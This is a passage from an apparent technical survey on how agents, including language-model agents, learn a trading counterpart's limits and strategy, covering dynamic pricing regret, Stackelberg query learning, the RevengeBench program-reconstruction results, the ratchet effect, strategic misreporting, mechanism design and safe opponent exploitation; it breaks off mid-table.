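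Kleinberg and Leighton's policy reduces this to log log T, and they proved that no policy can improve on that by more than a constant factor. It tests prices close to the bottom of the remaining range. If the full range has width 1 and the remaining range has width Δ, the next price is about Δ² above the bottom. Suppose the full range is $100 wide and the seller knows that the buyer's limit is between $50 and $75, so Δ is one quarter. Halving would test $62.50, but this policy tests $56.25, because Δ² is one-sixteenth of the full range, or $6.25. If the buyer accepts, the seller tries $62.50. If the buyer refuses, the limit is between $50 and $56.25, and the next price is about 39 cents above $50.

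Each accepted price falls short of the limit by at most Δ, and the seller needs about 1/Δ acceptances to climb through the whole range, so together the acceptances cost no more than about one full-price sale. A refusal also costs at most one sale, but it shrinks the range from Δ to Δ². Starting from half the full range, four refusals shrink it to a quarter, a sixteenth, 1/256 and then 1/65,536, so the seller loses few sales before the remaining uncertainty is negligible.

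The problem is harder if buyers have different limits. A refusal then reveals one buyer's limit only roughly, and the seller has to repeat a price to learn how often buyers accept it. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret grows at about √T if the limits are independent draws from one unknown distribution, and at about T^(2/3) if they can follow any sequence. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Supply* (2011) gives the √T bound with a constant that depends on the demand curve, and the version that Johari and Schmit use requires expected revenue to have a single, well-behaved peak.

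| What the seller faces | Growth of regret | Value at T = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed limit, searched by halving | log₂ T | 13 |
| One fixed limit, searched cautiously | log₂ log₂ T | 4 |
| Limits drawn from one distribution | √T | 100 |
| Any sequence of limits | T^(2/3) | 464 |

These values measure only how fast regret grows. Actual losses also depend on constant factors, which may matter more than the growth rates for an agent that makes five or ten purchases.

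Learning is still difficult when the agent knows the possible limits in advance. *Dynamic Pricing with Finitely Many Unknown Valuations* (2018) considers customers whose limits take only K values. Even if the seller knows all K values, its worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(KT), because it still has to learn how common each one is. A buyer that meets a series of new sellers with limits of $60 or $90, in unknown proportions, has the same problem.

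Paes Leme and Schneider extended cautious search to products with several features. They assume that a buyer places a fixed, hidden value on each feature and will pay up to the sum for a product. If a buyer pays $50 for a product with two units of storage and one of battery life, then twice its value for storage plus its value for battery life is at least $50. Each answer rules out part of the space of possible values. The seller cannot choose which products come up, so it may learn the value of one combination of features precisely but learn very little about another. Their algorithm tracks several measures of the remaining region, such as its area and perimeter in two dimensions, because a long, thin region can have a small area and still leave the price very uncertain. The algorithm's regret also grows as log log T, multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of features.

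The search for one fixed limit works only if the buyer answers truthfully. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (2014) states this condition for the log log T bound. A buyer that expects its answers to affect later prices can gain by refusing a price it could afford. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) addresses this problem.

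### Learning preferences from best responses

A prober can also learn how a counterpart weighs several outcomes. Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala (2009), in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To*, studied this in *Stackelberg games*, where a leader commits to a policy and a follower sees it and chooses its best response. The leader's policy can include chance, as when Los Angeles International Airport used a system based on such games to place road checkpoints at random.

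In a market, the leader might be a buyer that announces how often it will inspect deliveries, and the follower a seller that chooses between sending good and inferior items. Suppose the seller gains $20 by sending an inferior item if the buyer does not inspect it, and loses $80 if the buyer does. The seller will then send inferior items if the chance of inspection is below 20%, but the buyer does not know either dollar amount.

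Here, a *query* means announcing a policy and seeing the response. The buyer announces a 50% chance of inspection, then 25%, and receives a good item each time. It then tries 12.5% and receives an inferior one. Two more queries, at 18.75% and about 21.9%, place the threshold between those two figures. The buyer can now get good items with few inspections. If it found the exact threshold, it would also know that getting caught costs the seller four times what it gains by cheating. It would not know the amounts, because a seller with $40 to gain and $160 to lose would respond in the same way.

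With more actions, the leader's possible policies form a space with several dimensions. Each of the follower's actions is the best response in one region of that space, and the boundaries between regions are flat. Letchford and colleagues' algorithm tries random policies until it has found at least one in every region that isn't too small. It then takes two policies that drew different responses and repeatedly halves the line between them until it reaches a boundary. It repeats this nearby until it has enough points to locate the whole boundary. Once it has all the boundaries, it can calculate the leader's best policy without further queries.

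If the leader has d actions and the follower has k, the number of queries grows in proportion to

(k log k)/ε + d k² L

where ε is the share of the space taken up by the smallest region the algorithm looks for, and L is the required precision in binary digits. With five actions on each side, a smallest region of 1% and ten digits of precision, this comes to about 2,000, before constant factors. That is far too many for a single negotiation, but a large automated buyer might make that many purchases in a day.

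The formula can give a very large number of queries, because the smallest region may be tiny. Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, point out that the method's worst-case number of queries grows exponentially with the number of leader actions and the precision of the payoffs. Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, improved on this and proved that exponential growth is unavoidable when both players have many actions. Bacchiocchi and colleagues match that limit with weaker assumptions. For example, they no longer require an indifferent follower to choose whichever response suits the algorithm. The task remains manageable if either player has only a few actions, as when a seller can only accept, refuse or leave.

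A follower can also use queries to learn about the leader. *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer* (2023) considers a follower that creates many fake identities and reports different preferences under each. The leader believes each identity is a different follower and announces its best policy for each one, which gradually reveals the leader's payoffs. In a marketplace, a seller with many accounts could test a buyer's agent this way.

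Letchford and colleagues assume that the follower is myopic or that the leader meets a new follower each time, to rule out misleading responses. *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) instead studies opponents that plan ahead.

### Recovering whole programs in RevengeBench

A real agent's policy may be a long program with many special cases, which no single limit or table of payoffs can describe. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can reconstruct such a program from its behaviour. It used 75 hidden game-playing programs, 15 for each of five games: poker; BattleSnake, in which snakes compete on a grid; RoboCode, a simulated robot battle; and Halite and RobotRumble, in which each player controls many pieces.

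Other language models had written the programs for earlier tournaments. From about 15,000 files, Rahmani and colleagues selected 40 distinct, working programs per game and used the 15 strongest as targets. The targets ranged from 29 to 443 lines of code.

The model under test, called the learner, worked for five rounds. In each round it received records of the target playing 20 different opponents. It could also write up to five opponents of its own as probes, have the target play them and study the results, but it could not place the target in a situation of its choice. The learner then submitted a program meant to act as the target would.

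To score a submission, Rahmani and colleagues compared its actions with the target's in situations the target had faced in other games. The distance between two actions runs from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. In poker, if the target bets 100 chips, betting 90 is a small error, while folding gets a distance of 1. The main result is the share of a simple starter program's distance from the target that the learner eliminated.

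Across twelve models, the share ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5, but GPT-5.5 reached 83% when Rahmani and colleagues gave it different agent software and let it reason for longer. Poker was the easiest game, with most models closing more than 60% of the distance, while results in RobotRumble ranged from 5% to 72%. Stronger targets were not noticeably harder to copy.

Most models attempted each target only once. When Rahmani and colleagues ran one model five times, its scores in poker and BattleSnake were fairly stable, but in the other three games the ranking of targets by difficulty changed a lot between runs. Small differences between models in those three games are therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

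To measure what probing adds, Rahmani and colleagues also ran four of the models without probes. The table shows the average remaining distance, so lower is better:

| Model | Watching only | Watching and probing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.22 | 0.23 |

The average gain was only 0.013. Rahmani and colleagues count an improvement in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but by their own averages, probing did worse in five. The largest loss was in BattleSnake, where GPT-5.4-mini's distance rose from 0.21 without probes to 0.32 with them. They write in the introduction that probing helps some models and does not hurt others, which is hard to reconcile with this result.

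The design of the benchmark may partly explain why the gain was so small. The learner already saw the target play 20 varied opponents per round, far more than a buyer usually sees of a seller. The scoring also used games against ordinary opponents, so a probe that uncovered a rare behaviour, such as the seller's rule of accepting any offer after ten rounds, would barely improve the score even if it revealed the target's most damaging weakness.

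The quality of the probes also varied. In BattleSnake, GPT-5 wrote an opponent that followed fixed rules and avoided walls and occupied squares. Games against it would last longer and put the target in more varied situations, and the fixed rules made the target's choices easier to interpret. GPT-5 suspected that the target headed for the nearest food and preferred vertical moves when two routes were equally short, so it looked for positions where a vertical and a horizontal move both brought the food closer. Like the $60 offer, such positions are useful because the competing explanations predict different replies.

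GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that stood still or did nothing. A passive opponent can show how the target behaves when left alone, but not how it responds to threats or competition. Some probes also failed because their code did not run. Even with good evidence, the models sometimes made their reconstructions worse. The final program was worse than an earlier version for 16% to 55% of targets, depending on the model.

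Rahmani and colleagues then tested whether the recovered code helps an agent win. Five language models wrote programs to beat the targets, revising them over five rounds of 30 games. Each model worked with only the rules of the game, with the recovered code, and with the target's true code. All five won more often with the recovered code than with the rules alone, and more often still with the true code. Weaker models gained the most. GPT-5 gained little overall because it learned to beat the targets from the results of its own games.

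This is better evidence of practical value than prediction scores alone, but the test favoured the method. It used only the five best-recovered targets in each of four games and left out poker. It therefore shows that a good reconstruction can help, but not whether a typical one does. The paper also gives the number of tournaments as 540 in one place and 720 in another.

In all these tests, the targets were fixed programs that did not learn, hide their strategy or react to being probed. None of the games involved buying or selling, and a failed probe used up part of the learner's budget but never made it lose a deal. Rahmani and colleagues expect agents that respond to observation or probing to be substantially harder to reconstruct.

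## What can be learned from a counterpart that expects to be tested?

The price searches described so far work because the seller treats every offer as if it were the last. A seller that thinks ahead may do better by lying. Suppose the buyer in the running example wants one item today and another tomorrow, and opens with $60. If a seller with a $60 limit accepts, it earns nothing today and reveals its limit, so the buyer will offer $60 again tomorrow and the seller will again earn nothing. If it refuses, a buyer that believes the refusal will mistake it for the $90 seller and offer $90 tomorrow, overpaying by $30, which the seller earns as profit.

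### The price of an honest answer

The buyer can pay the seller to be honest. Let δ be the weight both sides put on the second purchase, so that with δ = 0.5 a dollar tomorrow counts as 50 cents today. If the $60 seller accepts a first offer of p, it gains p − 60 today and nothing tomorrow. If it refuses, it gains $30 tomorrow, which counts as 30δ. The lowest offer that makes it reveal itself is therefore

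p = 60 + 30δ

With δ = 0.5, that is $75. The $90 seller refuses $75, so one offer distinguishes the two sellers. If the buyer faces the $60 seller, it earns $25 today and $40 tomorrow, for a total of $45 after halving tomorrow's earnings. If it faces the $90 seller, it earns nothing today and $10 tomorrow, which counts as $5. The average of the two totals is $25.

A buyer that doesn't try to learn anything can offer $90 today, which both sellers accept, and $60 tomorrow, which is its best single offer. That earns $20 on average, so the test is worth $5. In general, the test is worth $10(1 − δ), which falls to zero when tomorrow's purchase matters as much as today's.

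A lower offer, such as $61, gives the buyer partial information about the seller's limit. If the $60 seller always refused, a refusal would carry no information, the buyer would offer $60 tomorrow, and the seller would have done better to take the $61. If it always accepted, a refusal would convince the buyer that the limit was $90, so the seller would do better to refuse. In equilibrium, the $60 seller accepts two-thirds of the time. A refusal then lowers the probability the buyer assigns to a $60 limit to 25%, at which point offers of $60 and $90 earn the buyer the same amount on average. The buyer offers $90 one time in fifteen, which leaves the $60 seller indifferent between accepting and refusing the $61.

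The buyer would do better than any of this if it could commit to offering $60 on both days, whatever the seller replied. The $60 seller would then gain nothing by refusing.

| Buyer's plan, with δ = 0.5 | Average total |
|---|---|
| Open at $60 with a seller that answers honestly, then adapt | $32.50 |
| Make a binding promise to offer $60 both times | $30 |
| Offer $75, then adapt | $25 |
| Offer $61, then adapt | $23 |
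| Offer $90, then $60 | $20 |

The promise is hard to keep because, after a refusal, the buyer knows it faces the $90 seller and could earn $10 by breaking its word. A $60 seller that expects the buyer to do this will also refuse.

Economists call this problem the *ratchet effect*. The name comes from economic planning. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) describes how planners almost universally used a firm's current performance to set its future targets, so a firm that did well got a harder target. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) analyses planners who cannot commit to a rule for revising targets, and firms that underproduce as a result.

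In the previous section, more purchases made the answer more valuable. With a seller that plans ahead, they also make it more expensive. If W is the combined weight of all later purchases, the revealing price is 60 + 30W dollars. With nine later purchases that count in full, the buyer would have to pay $330 for an item worth $100. But the test already fails once the price reaches $90, because the $90 seller accepts it too and then refuses the low offers that follow, so an acceptance no longer shows which seller the buyer faces.

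The buyer's task is also easier than usual when there are only two possible limits. *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1985) studies a regulator that pays a firm over two periods, where the firm's efficiency can lie anywhere in a range and only the firm knows it. If each firm's first-period costs revealed its efficiency, the regulator would leave it no profit in the second period. A firm can avoid this by letting its costs come out slightly high, so that it looks slightly less efficient. Small changes around its most profitable cost level barely affect profit, so the firm gives up almost no profit now and earns a definite profit later. Every firm except the least efficient has this incentive, so no first-period payment scheme can make all of them reveal their efficiency.

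### Why a patient buyer defeats a learning seller

Amin and colleagues study the case where the seller does the probing. Their setting is online advertising, where the same advertiser may buy thousands of ad slots a day and is often the only bidder. The seller announces its pricing algorithm, and the buyer responds to maximize its total earnings over all rounds.

A buyer can hold prices down by refusing high offers, even when the seller uses a *no-regret learner*, an algorithm whose average payoff approaches that of the best single fixed price in hindsight. Suppose the buyer values each slot at $50 but refuses every price above $1. Higher prices earn nothing, so the algorithm settles near $1. Its guarantee still holds, because $1 is the best fixed price against this buyer, but the seller earns about $1 a slot when an honest buyer would have paid almost $50.

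Amin and colleagues therefore measure *strategic regret*, the shortfall from what the seller would have earned by offering the best fixed price to an honest buyer. They prove that for any pricing algorithm there is some buyer against which strategic regret is at least

T_γ / 12

where prices run from 0 to 1 and T_γ is the sum of the weights the buyer puts on all the rounds. If each round counts 99% as much as the one before, the weights never add up to more than 100, and the bound is about eight sales at the highest possible price. If the buyer gives 10,000 rounds equal weight, the bound is 833 such sales, and it keeps growing in proportion to the number of rounds. The seller in this model weights all rounds equally, so it can profit from learning only if the buyer is less patient than it is.

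A seller can still learn what a buyer will pay by setting its prices at random. The buyer then has no reason to lie, because no answer affects a later price, and the seller soon has a good estimate. But if the seller starts to base prices on the answers, a patient buyer will change its answers.

The seller can make lying too slow to be worthwhile for an impatient buyer. In one algorithm by Amin and colleagues, the seller starts at the top price, cuts it by a small percentage after each refusal and never raises it. Over 10,000 rounds the cut is about 1%, so a buyer would have to refuse 70 offers to bring the price down from $100 to $50. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* proves that regret grows at least as fast as √T for a broad family of algorithms that includes this one. It also gives an algorithm that deters false refusals and so comes much closer to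 the theoretical minimum.

Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Is Knowledge Power?*, extend the pessimistic result beyond pricing. They point out that most proofs that an uninformed player can learn to reach a good outcome assume a counterpart that doesn't plan ahead. In their model, both players choose their learning algorithms strategically, but only one knows the game. The informed player can always reach an equilibrium in which it earns as much as if it had led and the other player had best-responded. In some games, the uninformed player cannot do this in any equilibrium. Either it can't learn enough from the informed player's moves, or it could, but the informed player would switch to a less revealing algorithm if it used what it learned.

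In real markets, some counterparts plan ahead and others do not. Patel, Pountourakis and Taggart (2025), in *Repeated Sales with Heterogeneous Buyer Sophistication*, study a seller facing a single buyer that may be either kind. Earlier work predicts that if all buyers are patient and plan ahead, and some value the item at almost nothing, the seller in a long relationship ends up giving the item away every day. Patel and colleagues prove that this equilibrium disappears once there is any chance that the buyer is naive and does not plan ahead. There are then natural equilibria in which the seller learns about the buyer and earns a substantial share of what it could have earned by making a binding promise, even if naive buyers are very rare.

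With only two purchases, however, if almost all buyers plan ahead, adding a few naive ones lowers the seller's revenue, because a refusal is then more likely to be genuine, which makes a bluff more believable. A prober facing a mix of naive and sophisticated agents can't assume that the naive ones will help it.

### Posing as a different type

A counterpart can also mislead a prober about more than a price. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) considers a follower that answers every query as a follower with different payoffs would. The leader, here the prober, then learns the best policy for those payoffs rather than for the follower's real ones.

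In their example, a ranger can patrol only one of two areas, and a poacher chooses where to hunt. The poacher loses 1 if caught. One type of poacher gains 3 from a successful hunt in area 1 and only 1/3 in area 2, while the other gains 1 in either. Against the first type, the ranger should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time, which reduces the poacher's expected gain to 0. Against the second, the ranger should divide patrols evenly. If a poacher of the first type behaves like the second, the ranger divides patrols evenly, and the poacher's expected gain rises from 0 to 1 while the ranger's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.

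More queries don't help the ranger, because a consistent imitator gives the same answers as the type it imitates. The ranger can instead make imitation unrewarding. If the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, the second type of poacher will prefer area 2. A poacher posing as that type must then hunt there too, where it has little to gain, so it would do better to behave honestly. Against real poachers of the second type, this change barely hurts the ranger.

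In *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020), the follower can invent any payoffs instead of copying a known type. One of the paper's examples can be adapted to a market. Suppose a buyer (the leader) places many orders with a seller (the follower) and decides on what share of them to demand a $10 discount. The seller earns $10 on an order without the discount and nothing on an order with it, and it could earn $1 per order by selling elsewhere. The buyer's best policy is to demand the discount on 90% of orders, which leaves the seller just enough to stay. But if the seller stops supplying whenever the share goes above 10% during the buyer's tests, the buyer concludes that the seller could earn $9 elsewhere and demands the discount on only 10% of orders. The seller then averages $9 per order instead of $1, and the buyer saves an average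 of $1 per order instead of $9.

Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower with full knowledge of the game can efficiently compute the most profitable lie, or one arbitrarily close to it. The leader's problem is harder. Gan and colleagues show that even an approximately optimal policy against imitators is computationally intractable in general, although it becomes tractable if the leader can randomise over policies and requires that honesty be each type's best choice. The lie's effect is limited because the leader can always fall back on the policy that does best against the most hostile replies. A careless liar may also reveal that it is lying, because real payoffs divide the leader's policies into regions with flat boundaries, which arbitrary false answers may fail to do.

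Deception can help both sides. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. Gan and colleagues describe a follower that falsely appears to prefer mutual cooperation, so the leader cooperates and each player loses 1 instead of 2.

### Questions with a truthful best answer

A prober can set rules under which an agent gains nothing by lying, instead of trying to catch its lies. Designing such rules is part of *mechanism design*, and the best-known example is the *second-price auction*, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a seller collects sealed bids from three agents whose owners will pay up to $100, $80 and $65. If all three bid their limits, the first wins, pays $80 and gains $20. Bidding $90 would have changed nothing, and bidding $75 would have lost it the item. The second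 agent could win by bidding $101, but it would then pay $100 for something worth $80 to its owner. An agent's bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it does, so no bid does better than its true limit, whatever the others bid. A buyer can run the same auction in reverse by choosing the seller with the lowest ask and paying the second-lowest ask.

With a single counterpart there is no second bid, but a random number can take its place. The buyer seals a random price between $60 and $100 in an envelope, asks the seller for its limit, and buys at the sealed price if that is at least the stated limit. A seller with a $60 limit gains nothing by claiming $70, and it loses a profitable sale if the sealed price is between $60 and $70. But the buyer earns about $10.60 on average in the running example, compared with $20 from offering $60, so the honest answer costs it more than $9.

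Agents don't always recognise that honesty is their best strategy. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, had four older language models bid in second-price auctions for items worth up to $49 to them. All four bid too low, by averages ranging from $0.50 to $5.30. Their most common written plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids. When Zhu and colleagues explained that a bid decides whether the agent wins, not what it pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95. Asking the models to think about the other bidders increased the average error.

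Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* that GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly what the item was worth to it, while people tend to bid too much. An agent that treats every bid as the bidder's true limit will therefore be roughly right about a capable model but will underestimate the limits of many weaker ones.

A buyer can learn a seller's limit without asking for it by offering a *menu* of deals and seeing which one the seller chooses. Suppose the buyer needs two items urgently, valuing them at $150 each, and could use eight more at $100 each. It offers the seller a choice between selling ten items at $67 each and selling two at $90 each. A seller with a limit of $60 takes the large order, because it gains $70 from that and $60 from the small one. A seller with a limit of $90 takes the small order, because it would lose money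 on the large one. If the two types are equally likely, the buyer earns $275 on average, compared with $250 if it offers $60 each for all ten and $200 if it offers $90 each. The buyer has to pay the $60 seller $7 an item above its limit, because at less than $66 an item that seller would gain more by posing as the other type and taking the small order.

Arunachaleswaran and colleagues show that committing to a learning algorithm amounts to offering a menu. A counterpart that knows the prober's algorithm can choose among the long-run patterns of play that its own actions could produce. The prober must then assign an outcome to each possible type of counterpart so that no type prefers another's. If the prober restricts itself to no-regret algorithms, it can compute the best assignment efficiently.

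This approach rests on the *revelation principle*. For any set of rules and any equilibrium under them, however much bluffing it involves, there is another set of rules under which each agent is asked for its type, honesty is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same. The new rules apply the strategy that an agent of the reported type would have used under the old ones. For the two purchases with δ = 0.5, the buyer could ask the seller for its limit and promise $75 today and $60 tomorrow if it says $60, or no sale today and $90 tomorrow if it says $90. The $60 seller gains $15 either way, so it has no reason to lie. The principle lets a designer search only among mechanisms that make honesty an equilibrium, but the $60 seller still gets the $15 that bluffing would have earned it.

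### What happens to the answer afterwards

All these mechanisms depend on the prober keeping its word. In the auction above, a seller that sees the $100 bid could invent a rival bid of $99 and collect $19 more. A bidder that expects this will bid less than its limit.

Even an honestly run second-price auction can reward dishonest bidding if it is repeated. Suppose the seller uses today's highest bid as tomorrow's minimum price, and a bidder that values the item at $100 faces a rival bid of $80. The bidder pays $80 today whether it bids $100 or $81, but bidding $100 raises the price it pays tomorrow from $81 to $100. *Bring Your Own Objective* (2026), a paper on data-centre networks, proves that truthful bidding stays optimal in repeated second-price auctions if a bid doesn't affect future prices. A prober that uses what it learns from bids to set later prices violates that condition.

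In Laffont and Tirole's model, the regulator does best by committing to offer the same terms twice, regardless of what it learns in the first period. *Dynamic Pricing with Limited Commitment* (2021) similarly finds that the ratchet effect eliminates a seller's gains from adapting prices to a buyer's behaviour, and that the seller does best to post all its prices in advance. *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (2014) notes that without commitment, the revelation principle fails in many repeated sales.

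A promise not to exploit a counterpart's answer can also fail if the answer passes to someone the promise doesn't bind. Laffont and Tirole give the example of a government that cannot bind its successors. A buyer's agent is in a similar position if its owner keeps the negotiation log and can change the agent's instructions before the next purchase.

Reputation can sometimes replace a binding promise. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) studies an employer-like principal that deals with several agents, all of whom can see when it changes the terms after learning an agent's private information. Once it breaks a promise, the agents stop revealing information. If everyone is patient enough, private information comes out either completely, one agent at a time, or not at all. Reputation can play this role only if counterparts can see the prober's record and the prober wants to keep trading under the same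 name.

### When both limits are hidden

So far only the seller's limit has been uncertain, so the buyer could always get a deal by offering $90. When both sides have hidden limits, lost deals are unavoidable. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved this in 1983. Their theorem assumes that the two limits are independent, that each can fall anywhere in a known range, and that the ranges overlap, so that a deal may or may not be possible. No rules can then achieve all of the following in equilibrium:

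- the two sides trade whenever the buyer's limit is above the seller's, and only then;
- neither side expects to lose by taking part;
- no outsider has to add money.

A natural attempt to get around the theorem is to have the buyer pay the seller's stated limit and the seller receive the buyer's stated limit. Neither side's statement affects its own price, so both can safely tell the truth. But if the buyer's limit is $100 and the seller's is $60, the buyer pays $60, the seller receives $100, and someone else has to supply the missing $40.

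By the revelation principle, the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem covers every form of bargaining, including free conversation between language models. If the buyer's and seller's limits are each equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100, the best possible rules produce a deal only when the buyer's limit is at least $25 above the seller's. The two sides then miss 44% of the deals that would have benefited both, but lose only about 16% of the total possible gain, because most of the missed deals were worth little. An agent that walks away from a possible deal may therefore be bargaining well, because its threats to refuse are believable only if it sometimes follows through.

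*LLMs at the Bargaining Table* (Deng, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2024) reports that agents seemed to trade more often than theory allows. Two copies of Gemini 1.0 Ultra, neither of which knew the other's price limit, traded in about 92% of cases, compared with a theoretical maximum of about 74% in related models. The comparison is loose because the theory requires each agent to have probabilities for the other's price limit, and these agents were given none. The theory also applies only to agents that bluff as much as benefits them. If these agents closed more deals because they conceded too readily, more strategic agents might close fewer.

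## How is a predictable or learning counterpart exploited, and at what risk?

An agent that has learned how its counterpart behaves can play a best response, but if its model is wrong, that response may earn less than ignoring the model. Against the seller's agent that accepts up to $10 below its owner's limit under pressure, offering $50 instead of $60 raised the buyer's average gain from $20 to $25. If the agent instead holds firm, it refuses $50 whatever its owner's limit, and the buyer earns nothing. Compared with offering $60, offering $50 therefore earns the buyer an average of $5 more if the agent has the weakness and $20 less if it doesn't, so the buyer should offer $50 only if it is more than 80% sure of the weakness.

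### How much to risk on a model

The trade-off is easiest to calculate in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 and a loss scores -1. The equilibrium strategy is to choose each move at random a third of the time, which averages zero against any opponent. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 a round. But if the opponent switches to always playing scissors, paper loses every round. The opponent may even have overplayed rock as bait, which doesn't lower its average score while the other player is still playing the equilibrium strategy.

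A cautious player can play its best response to the model with probability w and the equilibrium otherwise. It then earns 0.25w and risks w, so the risk is always four times the gain. Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, found a better compromise by modifying the game so that the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can play anything otherwise. The player's equilibrium strategy in that game is a *restricted Nash response*. It is ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 and a best response to the model when p is 1.

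In the example, if p is below two-thirds, the opponent can use its free moves to offset its excess of rock, so the response is still to play the equilibrium strategy. If p is between two-thirds and eight-ninths, the response is to play rock a third of the time and paper two-thirds of the time. Above eight-ninths, the response is to always play paper.

| Strategy | Average gain if the model is right | Worst average loss |
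|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium play | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with w = 1/3, otherwise equilibrium | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| Paper with w = 2/3, otherwise equilibrium | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Rock 1/3, paper 2/3 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | 1 |

The restricted response carries half the risk of the mixture that earns the same amount. It drops scissors, which loses to rock, and keeps some rock to beat an opponent who would counter paper with scissors. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or smaller worst-case loss earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response.

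They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em. For each of seven poker programs, they built a model from the program's choices, typically over 5 million hands, and computed a best response and a restricted response. They chose p so that the restricted response could lose only about 100 millibets a hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, and a player that always folds loses 750 a hand. In each cell below, the first number is the average win against the modelled program, and the second is the average against the seven other programs in the tournament.

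| Modelled program | Best response | Restricted response | Equilibrium-style program |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 / −167 | 85 / 37 | 36 / 59 |
| A60 | 2,170 / −472 | 582 / 7 | 93 / 51 |
| S1399 | 118 / −30 | 112 / 50 | 68 / 54 |

The best responses lost heavily to opponents they were not designed for. The restricted responses still won on average, but by less than a program that did not model any opponent, so even a strategy that exploits one opponent cautiously wins less against others. Johanson and colleagues also built agents that chose among four counter-strategies during a match. An agent using restricted responses won more than equilibrium play did against two competition programs that none of the strategies targeted, while an agent using best responses did poorly.

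A buyer will rarely have millions of observations, so it also has to decide which apparent weaknesses are real. The agent in Li and Huang's *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) acts on an opponent's habit only when the evidence clearly distinguishes it from equilibrium play, and then assumes the smallest deviation that fits the evidence. The agent computes restricted responses for several values of p. Before using one, it calculates the most any opponent could win against that exact strategy and rejects it if the loss exceeds a set budget. A wrong model can therefore reduce the agent's gains but can't push its expected loss above the budget.

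In Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, every strategy the agent used stayed within a loss budget of 0.15 chips a hand, while a simple mixture of equilibrium play and a best response to the same kind of opponent model could lose 2.04. Against one opponent with many small weaknesses, a restricted response with p = 0.5 gained 46% as much as the best response and was 6% as exploitable. But checking that a strategy is safe requires searching the whole game, which is feasible in Leduc hold'em but not in a free-text negotiation.

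Another approach, from Ganzfried and Sandholm's *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015), is to risk only what the opponent's mistakes have already given away. The player's expected total then never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees. Suppose rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to all the others. An opponent that played it once against equilibrium play would give away one point, which the player could then risk by playing paper with certainty for one round. Lucky wins don't count, because a player also gets those against a perfect opponent. In the ordinary game, an opponent that overplays rock gives nothing away to equilibrium play, so a player that insists on this guarantee can never exploit that opponent.

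This standard assumes that the player knows an exact equilibrium, which is unrealistic in large games. In *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, Jeary and Turrini (2023) instead use the worst-case result of the player's approximate strategy as the baseline. In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) also argue that the traditional standard is too strict, because computational limits leave most strategies exploitable anyway.

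A worst-case guarantee is of little use in bargaining because the counterpart can always refuse every offer. The buyer's worst result is then zero whether it offers $50 or $90, so by that measure both offers are equally safe. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, consider games where both sides can gain and let an agent set its confidence in a prediction and the loss it will tolerate. A buyer deciding whether to offer $50 has to rely mostly on its confidence in the prediction, as in the 80% calculation.

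### Luring a learning buyer

An agent can also exploit the way a counterpart learns from experience. In the previous section, a buyer drove a learning seller's price down to $1 by refusing every higher price. The buyer used one policy throughout, but an agent can sometimes gain more by changing its policy partway through.

A no-regret learner may earn less in total than the best single action in hindsight would have, but this shortfall, called regret, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Many such learners are also *mean-based*, meaning they keep a running total of what each action would have earned and almost always choose one at or near the top. Formally, over T rounds and for a small number γ, an action whose total trails another's by more than γT is chosen with probability at most γ. With 1,000 rounds and γ = 0.01, an action more than 10 points behind has at most a 1% chance of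 being chosen. Standard algorithms such as multiplicative weights, which gives actions with higher past payoffs exponentially more weight, are mean-based.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how a seller can exploit a learning buyer. In one example, scaled up to dollars, the buyer values each item at $25 half the time, $50 a quarter of the time and $100 a quarter of the time. It learns separately what to do at each value. Over 600 rounds, the items are worth $30,000 to the buyer, and the best fixed price earns the seller $15,000.

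The seller lets the buyer either bid nothing and get nothing, or bid $100 and get the item at a price the seller chooses. The price is zero for the first 300 rounds and $100 for the last 300.

| Rounds | Price | Buyer when the item is worth $25 | When worth $50 | When worth $100 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
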